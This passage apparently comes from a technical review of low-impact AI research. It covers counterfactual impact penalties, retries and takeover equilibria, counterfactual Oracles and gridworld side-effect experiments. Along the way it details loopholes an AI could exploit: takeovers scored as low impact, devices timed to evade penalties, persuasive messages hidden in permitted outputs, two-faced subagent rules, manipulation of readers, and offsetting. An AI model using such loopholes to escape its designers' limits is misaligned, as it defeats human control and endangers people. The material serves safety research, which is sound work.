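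The effect should be small with a half-silvered mirror, since any plausible theory gives the photon roughly an even chance of passing through. A very rare failure can have a much larger effect. Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a million under standard physics, but the AI gives probability 1 in 10,000 to an unorthodox theory on which it blocks half of them. Given ¬X, the odds are about 50 to 1 for the unorthodox theory, and the baseline is almost certainly a world with strange physics. If the gas blocked one signal in a hundred under standard physics, the unorthodox theory's probability given ¬X would be only about 0.5 per cent. So designers can make the failure as rare as they like without affecting the baseline only if the AI is certain how the gas behaves.

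Chantiel considered writing present-day physics into the definitions of X and ¬X, but objected that this could be dangerous. The AI might invent a machine that would destroy the world under the true laws but do nothing under the laws in the definition, and so conclude that building it would have no impact. This is a good argument against fixing the physics, but setting the gas to "blocked" by intervention solves the original problem better. The AI then learns nothing about physics from the failure, so the unorthodox theory keeps its probability of 1 in 10,000, and the AI can still use the best physics it has in both branches.

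Chantiel also worried that hidden variables might determine apparently random quantum events, in which case learning X could reveal something about those variables. That would matter only if the variables also influenced something large, and Chantiel gives no reason to expect this.

### Pressing the switch again

Suppose people respond to a failed start, with probability r, by starting an identical AI that does what the first one would have done. Let P(V | on) be the probability of some outcome V if the AI runs, and P(V | off) its probability if no such AI ever runs. After a failed start, the world is a mixture of the two:

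P(V | ¬X) = r P(V | on) + (1 − r) P(V | off)

After a successful start, the probability is just P(V | on). Subtracting gives

P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X) = (1 − r) [P(V | on) − P(V | off)]

The measured difference is multiplied by 1 − r, so if r = 0.9, the penalty misses nine tenths of the impact. This assumes that the delay makes no difference and that whether people try again is otherwise unrelated to V. Comparing expected values instead of probabilities doesn't help, because expected values average over the same mixture.

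In the Shanghai example, the takeover had an R of 0.49 and scored −3.9. With r = 0.9, its R falls to 0.049 and its score rises to 0.51. The quiet plan scores 0.58, so the AI still prefers it, but the AI takes over if r is above about 0.915. Designers who knew r could compensate by dividing μ by 1 − r, which multiplies it by ten when r is 0.9. If people were certain to try again, R would be zero for every plan and no value of μ would help.

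A similar problem can arise without a failed start. Arbital's *Low impact* describes two AIs that share a task, each of which will do all of it if the other fails. Each AI reasons that if it did nothing, the other would do almost exactly the same things, so it concludes that it has almost no impact, although together they have a great deal. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing this problem. If the same people own both AIs, they could start both with one signal, so that ¬X means that neither runs, but they can't do this with somebody else's AI.

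Arbital adds that an AI might build its own backup. In the first round, the backup seems to add no impact, because the pair does what the AI would have done alone. In the next round, each can treat the other as its replacement, so neither seems to add any impact. This loophole works if the baseline is what would happen if the AI did nothing now, but not if the baseline is fixed before the AI first started, because an AI that never ran wouldn't have built a backup.

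### When each AI expects the next to do the same

The replacement, like the wire merchant with his copy of the code, makes the AI reason about its own decision, because the baseline now depends on what the replacement would do. The calculation above assumed that the AI's choice determines what happens in both branches, as in functional decision theory. A causal reasoner takes the replacement's behaviour as given and looks for the best response.

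The scores below use the Shanghai example with μ = 10 and r = 0.9. After a failed start, the index ends higher with probability 0.518 if the replacement would follow the quiet plan and 0.941 if it would take over.

| This AI's plan | Score if the replacement would be quiet | Score if the replacement would take over |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −0.18 | −4.41 |
| Quiet plan | 0.58 | −3.61 |
| Takeover | −3.72 | 0.51 |

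An AI acts quietly if it expects its replacement to do the same, and takes over if it expects the replacement to take over. Both patterns are equilibria, meaning that neither AI would do better by changing its plan while the other's stays the same. In the bad equilibrium, where both take over, the quiet plan looks destructive because it departs from a baseline in which the index almost always rises. Raising μ doesn't remove this equilibrium, since it also increases the penalty for that departure. In this example, the bad equilibrium exists whenever r, the chance that people try again, is above about 0.48.

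Chantiel gave the general argument, which covers replacements with a different design as well as identical copies. If every AI with this kind of penalty would destroy the world, and people would start another after each failure, then destroying the world counts as low impact, because a replacement would have destroyed it anyway. The argument shows that the penalty permits this outcome, but it doesn't show that the AI would choose it. An AI that starts by assuming an idle replacement will choose the quiet plan, which is also its best response to a quiet replacement. The designers would have to build in that starting assumption, because the penalty doesn't provide it.

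People might also fall back on a different safety method if the switch fails. Chantiel objected that if this method works, nobody needed the low-impact AI, and if it fails, the baseline is a ruined world that the low-impact AI is free to imitate. The first half seems too strong, since the other method might be safe but much slower or less useful. The second half is right, and it also applies to AIs that the designers don't control. If a rival company would release a catastrophic AI next year unless this AI came first, the baseline includes that catastrophe.

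A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* raised an earlier version of this question, asking what would happen if people needed a second AI within the fifty years before the penalty checks for traces. Armstrong answered that a second AI is no problem if it is independent of the first, because the difference between X and ¬X should stay undetectable whatever the second AI does. But a replacement is not independent, since it runs because the first AI failed to start, so his answer doesn't cover this case.

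### Waiting before trying again

If people waited before the next attempt, the penalty's baseline would have no AI for a while. Chantiel replied that the AI could time its effects to get around this. If people would start a replacement three months after a failure, the AI and its replacement could each build a device that goes off in the fourth month. The device might destroy the world or convert it into machinery under the AI's control. The same thing would happen at the same time in both branches, so the AI's penalty, R, would be low.

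This plan works against a penalty that measures deviations only in the distant future. A penalty based on the largest deviation at any moment would also penalize preparations during the first three months, if they changed enough of the measured variables. But a small device in a cellar might change very few of them. The two AIs don't need to communicate to choose the fourth month, because identical programs with the same information can choose the same date. The plan also depends on a high r, since otherwise the explosion would usually be missing from the baseline.

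The delay therefore has to last at least as long as the period the penalty covers. If the penalty is based on traces that remain after fifty years, people would have to leave the AI off for fifty years. People who had just built a useful machine and seen it fail through bad luck would find it hard to wait that long.

Armstrong hoped that the 1 per cent gate would make such restraint easier. People rarely plan for a one-in-a-million event, but they might insure against a 1 per cent failure or commit beforehand not to try again immediately. A commitment that brought r below 0.48 would remove the bad equilibrium in the Shanghai example. It would also answer the time-bomb objection if it lasted long enough, but it would do nothing about a rival's AI. The AI also has to believe the commitment, because it calculates R from its own estimate of r.

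Keeping people from learning whether the AI started would prevent both a scandal and another attempt if the switch failed. The private room in Armstrong's 2013 proposal would help, but people who see no useful result may still suspect a failure and build another AI.

### Leaving the replacement out

If people can't promise not to try again, the designers can make the AI behave as though they won't. The simplest way would be to give it a false belief, but Armstrong thinks such beliefs are dangerous and may not last. *Utility vs Probability*, one of his posts, gets the same behaviour by changing what the AI values. Let Z be an event the AI can't affect, and suppose it is choosing between actions α and ω. The expected advantage of α is

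P(Z) [u(α | Z) − u(ω | Z)] + P(¬Z) [u(α | ¬Z) − u(ω | ¬Z)]

Doubling every utility in the Z worlds doubles the first term, which has the same effect on the choice as doubling the odds of Z. Multiplying those utilities by zero removes the term, so the AI chooses as if Z were impossible, even though it still believes that Z may happen.

For the retry problem, Z would be "people start a replacement". Scaling u isn't enough, because R comes from probabilities. The designers also have to leave the Z worlds out of the baseline. This sets r to zero in the formula for R, which restores the full difference. It also removes the equilibrium problem, because the baseline no longer contains a replacement. However, if people nearly always try again, the worlds in which they don't may be odd ones, such as those where the laboratory closed. A random device that sometimes disabled the switch permanently would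 give people a more ordinary reason not to try again.

Adding a constant to the utility of every Z world doesn't affect the AI's choices unless it can influence Z, in which case the constant gives it a reason to bring Z about or prevent it. Armstrong suggests choosing the constant so that the AI expects equal utility with and without Z. Even then, the AI may again come to prefer one outcome when it learns something new. For example, if Z is the result of a coin toss and somebody the AI dislikes bets on it, the AI now cares how the coin lands. The constant therefore has to be right for everything that could happen before Z.

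### Counting only what the AI adds

Armstrong and Levinstein's footnote cites another method for the retry problem, from Armstrong's post *Acausal trade barriers*. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that have no contact but can predict each other. In the post's example, Clippy values paperclips and Stapley values staples. Each can make either ten of the item the other wants or one of the item it wants. They reason identically, so each expects the other to make the same choice. Both cooperate, and Clippy gets ten paperclips instead of one.

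Armstrong then replaces Clippy's utility p with

p′ = p − E(p | ¬X)

where ¬X means that Clippy never came on. Stapley can't see whether Clippy is on, so it would have made the ten paperclips anyway. If both cooperate, p′ is therefore about 10 − 10 = 0. If each makes its own item, Clippy's one paperclip would not have existed without it, so p′ = 1 − 0 = 1. With the same change to Stapley's utility, both stop cooperating.

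Armstrong and Levinstein don't work out how to adapt this to retries, but one way is to subtract E(u | ¬X) from the task score. Suppose the AI and its replacement would both choose plan a. With probability r the replacement earns the same u, so the AI gets credit for only 1 − r of its gain. Since R also shrinks by 1 − r, the whole score becomes

U′ = (1 − r) [u(a) − u(off) − μR₀(a)]

where R₀ is the impact the AI would have if nobody tried again. The factor 1 − r is the same for every plan, so it no longer affects which one is best. With r = 0.95, the quiet plan now scores 0.02 and the takeover −0.195, whereas the original score favoured the takeover.

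This answers the objection that retries hide the AI's impact, at least for an AI that treats its replacement's choice as its own. It doesn't remove the bad equilibrium for a causal reasoner. If the replacement's behaviour is already fixed, E(u | ¬X) is the same whatever the AI does, so subtracting it doesn't affect which action the AI prefers.

Armstrong had the same device in mind for an AI that waits for a weaker penalty. If people can't tell an idle AI from one that never started, they would weaken the penalty either way, so the AI gains nothing by waiting. But a commenter on *Acausal trade barriers* pointed out that some trading partners can check whether the AI exists. If Stapley makes paperclips only when Clippy is on, E(p | ¬X) is zero and cooperation gives Clippy p′ = 10 again. Armstrong later acknowledged that the method also fails for an AI inside a simulation.

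Another commenter thought the AI might replace everyone else who makes paperclips with its own subagents to claim credit for their work. Armstrong seems right to reply that the subtracted number comes from a world in which the AI never came on, so nothing the AI does to other producers can lower that number.

### Several AIs at once

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose indifference for a group of low-impact AIs whose separate decisions add up to a large effect. Each AI would act as if the others didn't exist or had no output. This would prevent an AI from choosing a plan that relies on the others to complete it, but their small effects could still add up by accident.

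Ignoring an AI that is running causes more problems than ignoring a replacement that would have run only after a failure. An AI that starts successfully never meets its replacement, but it may well meet the other AIs in its group. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI that must assume another is off, while watching that AI move around, will need complicated explanations for what it sees. They expect its behaviour to become undefined.

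*High impact from low impact continued* describes a worse case, which it calls a critical flaw. An AI that cares about its impact only if a second AI is off could build a robot that does the job safely when the second AI is off and does something else when it is on. The penalty then constrains the robot only in a situation that hardly ever occurs. Armstrong and Levinstein themselves call indifference a patch. They warn that people who keep patching an idea stop when they run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe.

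## Letting the AI have one useful effect: messages, laser coordinates and unread answers

*Reduced impact AI* uses the example of a comet heading for the Earth to show how an impact penalty can prevent an effect that people want. Governments have built a giant laser on the moon that could vaporise the comet, but they don't have enough data to aim it, so they ask a superintelligent AI for the coordinates. If the AI answers correctly, the planet survives because the AI was on, and few differences between X and ¬X could be larger. An AI with a heavy enough penalty therefore doesn't give the coordinates, and the comet hits the Earth.

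The designers need to exempt the rescue from the penalty. They can do this by including the rescue in both of the worlds that the AI compares, but they then have to decide how the planet would be saved in a world where the AI is off. Deleting a few variables from the list wouldn't work, because the planet's survival affects nearly all of them.

### A message typed by noise

Armstrong exempts a message. The AI sends its coordinates down one output wire, and O stands for whatever arrives at the other end. The penalty then compares futures that follow the same message. In the version that looks for traces after fifty years, the ratio becomes

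P(S | X, O, B) / P(S | ¬X, O, B)

and Armstrong and Levinstein change the version with cells in the same way:

R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

In both branches, the people at the laser receive the right coordinates, fire, and survive, so the penalty doesn't count the rescue. It doesn't count their excitement at having a working AI either, because in the ¬X world they receive the same message and draw the same conclusion. The penalty still covers everything the AI does by other means. If the AI also builds a secret factory, the penalty counts it because the factory exists in only one branch.

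The ¬X branch needs a message that no AI sent. Armstrong imagines that when the AI is off, the output wire is connected to an excited, noisy gas, whose random fluctuations produce a message. If the coordinates take 100 bits, the probability that this message contains the right ones is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The calculation still works, because conditional probability only requires the condition to be possible.

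Armstrong credits Daniel Dewey with noticing a flaw. Suppose you know that the start signal failed, and then a perfect set of coordinates arrives. You would think that something else, perhaps a passing cosmic ray, had started the AI, rather than that the gas had typed the coordinates, just as the conditioning agent came to believe in a stray current. So "¬X and O" mostly describes worlds in which the AI is running. The secret factory is then in both branches, and the AI can build it without penalty.

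The repair is to specify where the message came from. Armstrong replaces O in the second branch with Õ, which means that the gas, and nothing else, produced this message:

P(S | X, O, B) / P(S | ¬X, Õ, B)

The condition now includes the explanation of the message, so the message is no longer evidence that a cosmic ray started the computer, and that event keeps its tiny initial probability. Setting the message by intervention would have the same effect. Very short messages hardly need this fix, because the gas types any given ten-bit message about once in a thousand tries, presumably far more often than cosmic rays start computers.

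The message can still be dangerous to read. If the AI writes a text that persuades its reader to build a dangerous machine, the penalty doesn't count the machine, because in the other branch the gas types the same text and the reader builds the same machine. Armstrong says the result is more an AI with "no back channels" than one with a truly reduced impact. The designers can accept only coordinates, but digits beyond the laser's accuracy could still carry other information.

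A commenter thought that choosing the permitted range of O might be as hard as building a human-level AI. If the range is too narrow to contain a useful answer, the AI can let the comet destroy everything, which also removes all evidence of whether the AI was on. If it is too wide, the AI can pursue its goal through O without limit. The commenter doubted that any range was safe for a question like how to build a laser on the moon and aim it within twelve months. Armstrong replied that it seems enough, for the comet, to define O as the output of a particular wire and make sure that people learn nothing useful any other way. In particular, if people will run a second AI only because the first one worked, they must learn of its success only through O.

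Splitting a long answer among several AIs doesn't get around the limit on length. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an Oracle, which is an AI that can only answer questions. Its designers trust it with messages of at most five bits, but a question with 1,024 possible answers needs ten. Two Oracles could supply five bits each, but the combined answer could be harmful even if each half is harmless, and both Oracles might gain from producing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the split safe only if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

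The AI can do some work without an exemption. For example, if paperclips move in and out of its room all day and nobody counts them carefully, a few extra ones will leave no trace fifty years later. Armstrong also suggests reducing the penalty for effects that go through O instead of removing it entirely.

### Advice that turned out well

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest having a stand-in write the message if the AI stays off. The stand-in could be a person, a chatbot or a random selection of messages from the internet. A coherent message of any length would then no longer show that the AI had run. But the AI would minimise its penalty by imitating the stand-in perfectly, in which case its owners could more easily have used a chatbot.

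To get better answers than the stand-in's, Armstrong and Levinstein exempt success. Suppose the owners want stock market advice. If their fortune has grown tenfold after a year, they announce that the AI's advice was good. Call this announcement A, and let it take the place of O:

R = max |P(V | X, A) − P(V | ¬X, A)|

In their more exact example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random device picks one. The owners make the announcement if their stock outperforms all the others, so P(A | ¬X) = 1/1000. The baseline is a world in which the device happened to pick the winner, an ordinary world except that the owners are richer. An AI that finds the winner by good forecasting leaves a world much like that one, while an AI that ruins the other 999 companies leaves a very different one. Armstrong and Levinstein call this AI a "probability pump" because it makes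 a lucky outcome more probable. If it finds the winner half the time, it has multiplied the owners' chances by five hundred, and the penalty does not count this improvement.

The condition is the announcement rather than the wealth because an announcement is easier to define. Making the announcement the AI's goal would be dangerous, since the AI could fake it or force the owners to make it. In a world without the AI, though, the announcement is a reasonable sign that the advice worked.

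If luck would produce the success only once in a trillion tries, rather than once in a thousand, most of the announcements in the baseline would come from fraud or error, and the AI could imitate the fraud. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want P(A | ¬X) not to be too low, so the method is a poor fit for feats that almost never happen by chance.

Another gap in the formula is that it covers only the worlds where the owners make the announcement. If the AI's stock comes second, R places no limit on what the AI does next. The designers could close this gap by also comparing P(V | X, ¬A) with P(V | ¬X, ¬A) and penalizing the larger difference. Failure is common without the AI, so this second baseline also describes an ordinary world.

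### Half of the coordinates each

With two AIs, the designers can aim the laser without exempting any message or result. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, Alice supplies the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate, and a separate event starts each of them. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is off, and in those worlds she wants to give the correct x-coordinate and have a low impact. The laser will miss without Bob's coordinate, no matter what she says, so giving the correct answer has very little impact. Bob reasons the same way about her. Both are almost certainly on, so the laser gets both coordinates and hits.

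Suppose, for illustration, that each coordinate has a thousand possible values, and that a random value replaces the coordinate from any AI that is off. With both off, the laser hits once in a million times. If Alice is on and Bob is off, it hits once in a thousand. Her R is about 0.001, so with μ = 10 her penalty is 0.01, compared with a reward of, say, 1 for a correct answer. With both on, the laser hits every time and saves the planet, even though each AI calculates that its own effect is negligible.

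Alice can correctly believe that Bob is almost certainly on, but nothing that happens in the worlds where he is on affects her score. The penalty also covers her message, whereas it doesn't cover O. If she hid something dangerous in her coordinate, or escaped, the effects would show up in the worlds where Bob is off.

However, the comet hits in those worlds, so any harm after the impact counts for little because hardly anyone is left to suffer it. For example, Alice could check her figures with equipment bought on credit, under terms that would ruin the world's banks a month after the comet is due. Her calculation would leave out this harm because the banks are already gone in the worlds it covers. But in the real world the laser works, so the banks survive the comet and are ruined when the debts fall due.

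The design also depends on Alice being unable to observe Bob, so that the worlds she cares about are simple ones in which a signal failed. If they are robots in the same room, she has to explain how a switched-off Bob can be walking about. The most likely explanation might be that somebody is steering Bob's body by remote control and will supply the right y-coordinate. Her own correct answer would then save the planet, which is a high impact, so she would withhold it.

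Armstrong and Levinstein consider a way to let such robots work in the open. Alice would work out general rules of low impact for the case where Bob is off, such as "don't take over the world", and write them into a subagent. The designers would hope that the rules still hold when Bob is on. But the subagent might carry over too much from the case where Bob is off and conclude that low impact forbids helping to hit the comet. Designers could try to prevent that by requiring rules that hardly depend on whether Bob is on, or by treating a successful deflection like the announcement in the stock example.

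A rule that carries over too little is harder to exclude. For example, "if Bob is off, nothing happens; if Bob is on, a nuclear war starts" is safe in every world Alice cares about. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point with the word "grue", which applies to green things if they are examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. People find "green" more natural, but Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to tell natural categories from contrived ones like grue. The two-faced robot in *High impact from low impact continued* follows a rule of this kind.

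### Acting on an event without believing in it

Alice has to behave as though Bob were off while knowing that he is almost certainly on. Giving her the false belief that he is off would distort her other beliefs. *JFK was not assassinated prior probability zero events* describes an AI that cannot believe Kennedy was assassinated, whatever the evidence. It blames a conspiracy, and each time it fails to expose the conspiracy, it concludes that the conspiracy is more thorough. Eventually it expects new documents to support the assassination, because such competent conspirators would forge those too. After a very long search, it may consider a miracle more likely than such a perfect conspiracy.

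*False thermodynamic miracles* leaves the AI's beliefs alone and changes its utility function. A signal travels through a noisy gas. Let M be the event that the gas erases the signal and happens to write random bits in its place, which is the "miracle" of the title. The AI gets a constant score C in every world without M, and its usual score u in worlds with M. The expected score of an action a is

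P(¬M) C + P(M) E(u | M, a)

Subtracting the same expression for another action b leaves

P(M) [E(u | M, a) − E(u | M, b)]

The constant has dropped out, and P(M) multiplies everything that remains, so it can't change which action is better. The AI therefore chooses whatever would be best if M were certain, even if it correctly believes that M has a probability of one in a trillion. This method in effect multiplies the utilities of all worlds without M by zero, whereas the method in *Utility vs Probability* multiplied the utilities of some worlds by a chosen factor.

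This works only if M is possible and the AI can't affect its probability. If the probability depends on the action, the expected score is

C + P(M | a) [E(u | M, a) − C]

and the value of C matters again. When the AI expects u to be higher than C, it gains by making M more likely, and when it expects u to be lower, it gains by preventing M. The discussion of the post includes a practical case. Suppose the designers put explosives inside an AI and make it care only about worlds in which they never go off. It would then try hard to keep people away from the detonator button. The designers should instead make it care about worlds in which one particular wire in the detonator fails to carry the signal. In those worlds pressing the button does nothing, so the AI has no reason to prevent it.

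The post applies the construction to a second AI that starts only if it receives one exact 100-bit code. People send the correct code, and the first AI knows that it will almost certainly arrive. But in the worlds the first AI cares about, the gas has replaced the code with random bits, which match it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the first AI acts as if the second will stay off. Once the code arrives, the only worlds left that the first AI cares about are those in which the random bits happened to match the code, so it now acts as if the second AI is on.

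One might expect the AI to foresee this reversal and plan for it from the start. With ε for the probability of M, the code arrives with probability

(1 − ε) + ε2⁻¹⁰⁰

(The post gives this as 1 − ε, leaving out a negligible term.) Only the second part counts for the AI. The worlds in which the code fails to arrive have probability ε(1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰), and all of them count. So the AI gives the reversal almost no weight in its plans, even though it is almost certain to happen. On a real computer, C should be zero, because once the code has arrived, the relevant probability is so small that ordinary arithmetic would lose it to rounding next to a constant like 0.5.

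One commenter worried that, after strong evidence against a miracle, the remaining miracle worlds might be bizarre ones in which a demon is deceiving the AI, and that the AI's behaviour could become erratic. This is the same problem as with the two robots. Someone who replied accepted the concern but thought it could be solved.

Another commenter's objection seems more serious, because it applies even when everything works. He imagines a device that helps the AI slightly if a miracle has occurred and destroys the Earth if it hasn't. An AI that merely believed in the miracle would have some doubts and might leave the device alone. The AI in the post has no reason to hesitate, because it doesn't care what happens if the miracle hasn't occurred, which is almost certainly the case.

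A third commenter proposed a version that restores this concern partway through. A single bit, nearly always 1, takes the place of the code. If the bit is 0, the AI's score is u. If it is 1, the score is

u + E(u | 0) − E(u | 1)

where both expectations take account of everything that happened before the AI saw the bit. On average, the score after a 1 is E(u | 1) + E(u | 0) − E(u | 1) = E(u | 0), so until the bit arrives the AI plans as if it were 0. Once a 1 has arrived, the two added terms are fixed, and the AI simply maximises u in the real world. But a destructive device that it set up before seeing the bit would still have cost it nothing.

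### Scoring the answers nobody reads

These designs depend on worlds that nobody ever observes. The gas doesn't type laser coordinates, and Bob is practically always on, so nobody can check whether the AI has described the alternative correctly. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual Oracle also optimizes only for a rare case, but that case does happen from time to time, and an automatic system then scores the Oracle.

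They start from a pessimistic assumption, that at least one of the Oracle's possible answers would lead people to release it, and that release would earn it the highest possible reward. In their design, a device occasionally erases the answer before anyone sees it. If there is no erasure, the Oracle gets zero reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads it. The automatic system keeps a copy, waits to see what happens, and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. The reward is

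I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity people asked about, such as a share price in three months, o is the answer, and S is a scoring rule. This is the miracle construction with an erasure as the unlikely event and C = 0.

One suitable rule is S = −(F − o)². Its expected value after an erasure is

−Var(F | erased) − [E(F | erased) − o]²

The variance doesn't depend on o, because nobody has read o. The Oracle does best when the second term is zero, so it reports E(F | erased), the value of F it expects if nobody reads its answer. Manipulating a reader can't increase the reward, because the reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this as two linked copies of the world, one where someone reads the answer and one where nobody does. Only the copy where nobody reads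 it affects the reward, so the Oracle has no incentive to steer the other. All this assumes the Oracle can't manipulate the automatic system.

If the Oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment works is actually erased, its users must still test the treatment, or they can't score the answer. They must also not ask a second Oracle the same question. Otherwise the first would predict a world in which people read the second one's answer, when they wanted a prediction about a world without either answer. This is a milder form of the problem of pressing the switch again, because going without one answer is much easier than leaving an AI off for fifty years.

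Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, company number i earns 26 − i. If people see it, the company earns 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the prediction, so a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network learned only from predictions that were erased unread. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on the predictions people read did not. By this rule, if a network has learned the unread profits perfectly, actual profits are 30 per cent higher than its predictions when people read them, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies. The experiment confirms that an Oracle can learn the unread case from erased predictions alone. It doesn't test safety, because a network that outputs one number has no way to escape.

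*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the Oracle uses for planning. No answers are lost, but there are no real erasures to check the predictions against.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to the question. Anyone who asks an Oracle intends to read its answer, so the assumption "I never learn this answer" is false, and the Oracle describes the wrong world. For the company above, the forecast that comes true when people read it is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But more than one forecast can come true if announced, which leaves the Oracle to choose between them. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number correct, though 0.8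 only precariously. The Oracle's choice of answer therefore determines the startup's chance of success.

Heitzig's solution is for the Oracle to report a set of values. Whichever part of the set readers settle on, the resulting probability must lie in the set, and the set must contain only probabilities that can result this way. The Oracle reports the smallest such set, which always exists, so it has no choice about what to report. In simple cases where the set is an interval, it runs from the value without any information to the value that repeated forecasting would settle on. For the company, that would be 6 to 10.5, and the counterfactual Oracle gives only the lower end. The rule can still leave out good outcomes. If the startup's chance without any information is 0.4, the smallest set includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. A more even-handed version of the rule gives everything from 0.1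 to 0.9, which gives the founder much less information.

The objection is right for people who want to know what will happen to them, but it has less force when they want a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that a prediction of future risks ought to defeat itself, because people should act on it, so it should describe what would happen if nobody read it. Designers also need a prediction of the world without the AI's influence when they use that world as the baseline for an impact penalty.

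Another option is for the Oracle to forecast what would happen under each response its readers might choose. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified Covid example. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can be right, because a high probability leads to few cases and a low probability leads to many. The conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whether or not anyone reads it. The Oracle has to know which responses matter, and people have to list them when they ask.

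Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to remove the motive for manipulation during training. They train a predictor on a fixed set of data, so the consequences of its answers never reward or punish it, whether or not people read them. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse, and they specify what preparing the data must achieve but don't give a finished method. Their system also has a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the chance of harm too much compared with staying silent.

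## Comparing with doing nothing now: the conveyor-belt experiments

The designs so far all use the world in which the AI was never switched on as their baseline, and they need noisy gases, extra gates or people's restraint to make that world usable. Other researchers abandoned that baseline, and their agents instead compare each action with a null action, starting from the present moment.

The advantage comes from the distinction that Naiff and Goel draw between past and future events. An agent that asks what will happen if it does nothing from now on is asking about the future, so it needs causal reasoning but not counterfactual reasoning. In Pearl's notation, it has to estimate

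P(future | do(nothing now), everything observed so far)

which is the kind of calculation that tells a gardener what will happen if she turns off the sprinkler. The agent's record fits the supposition, because the agent really has been running until now, so no stray current is needed to explain it. It also doesn't have to know whether its waste heat caused last year's storm.

Armstrong's noisy wire also makes the question one about the future, by going back to the moment before the launch. Here the agent asks it again at every step, so whatever it has already done becomes part of the baseline. (An agent that knows its own code could still have trouble supposing that it is on but idle. The agents in these experiments don't reason about their code.)

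### The baselines in symbols

Most of this work describes the world as a Markov decision process. At each step t the world is in some state sₜ, the agent takes an action aₜ, and these two alone determine the probabilities of the next state. The symbol ∅ stands for the null action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, assume that it has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. At each step their agent receives

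r(sₜ, aₜ) − β d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the reward for the task, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and β does the job that μ did in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula. Write N(s) for the state that follows s when the agent takes the null action. The three baselines are then:

| Baseline | Definition | What the agent compares the present with |
|---|---|---|
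| Start state | s′ₜ = s₀ | The world when the agent began |
| Inaction | s′ₜ = N(N(…N(s₀))), with N applied t times | The world now, had the agent done nothing all along |
| Stepwise inaction | s′ₜ = N(sₜ₋₁) | The world now, had the agent done nothing instead of its last action |

If the world contains chance events, N(s) is a random state, so the last two baselines are random too.

### Sushi and a vase

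Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. Their agent used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each state. It explored less and less over 9,000 attempts, then made 1,000 more without exploring. It used a simulator to find out what the null action would have led to. For each penalty, the experimenters tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best result on a score the agent never saw. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as its designers wanted, and 0 means it did what they feared. This tuning gives the penalties an advantage they wouldn't have in a real system, because its designers would have no such score to tune against.

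In the first test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the sushi off the belt. With the start-state baseline and either of the two more refined measures of distance described below, the agent pushed the sushi off and scored 0. The starting state can't be restored once the sushi is eaten, so the agent prevented the meal. Researchers call it interference when an agent stops a change that other people or natural processes would have caused. With the inaction and stepwise baselines, the person eats the sushi in the baseline world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere, and it scored close to 1.

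The second test puts a vase on the belt. The vase will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The start-state baseline works well here, since the vase was intact at the start. The inaction baseline causes trouble because the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so from then on an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every step. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty for this is 0.5 points a step and that 18 steps remain after the rescue. The agent loses 9 points if it leaves the vase off the belt, but only 2 if it puts the vase back and it breaks four steps after the rescue. The agent keeps its 50 points either way, so it puts the vase back. This is called offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own useful work to return to the baseline.

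Several penalties with the inaction baseline scored 0 in this test. Some versions avoided this because they penalised only permanent losses. Taking the vase off the belt can be undone, so it carried no penalty and the agent had nothing to offset. With the stepwise baseline, every penalty did well. The agent is penalised only once, when it takes the vase off. At the next step, doing nothing would leave the vase where it is, so leaving it there adds no further penalty.

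An agent with no penalty did reasonably well, scoring 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test. These experiments therefore show that a badly chosen penalty can make such an agent behave worse.

### Counting what remains possible

A third test concerns the distance measure, d. A box blocks the agent's way to its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it will stay for good, but it can instead push the box to one side by taking a slightly longer route. Without a penalty, the agent takes the shortest route.

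An obvious measure is how hard it is to get from the present state back to the baseline state. The reachability of y from x, written R(x; y), is the largest expected value of γᴺ that the agent could achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a number just below 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y, shrinks as the number of steps grows, and is 0 if the agent can never arrive. The measure is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ). It failed the box test with every baseline. After pushing the box to one side, the agent can push it back, but that leaves the agent on a different side of the box from where it started, so the starting state is out of reach whichever way the box went. The penalty is 1 in both cases, just as it would be 1 for breaking one vase or a hundred.

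Relative reachability counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:
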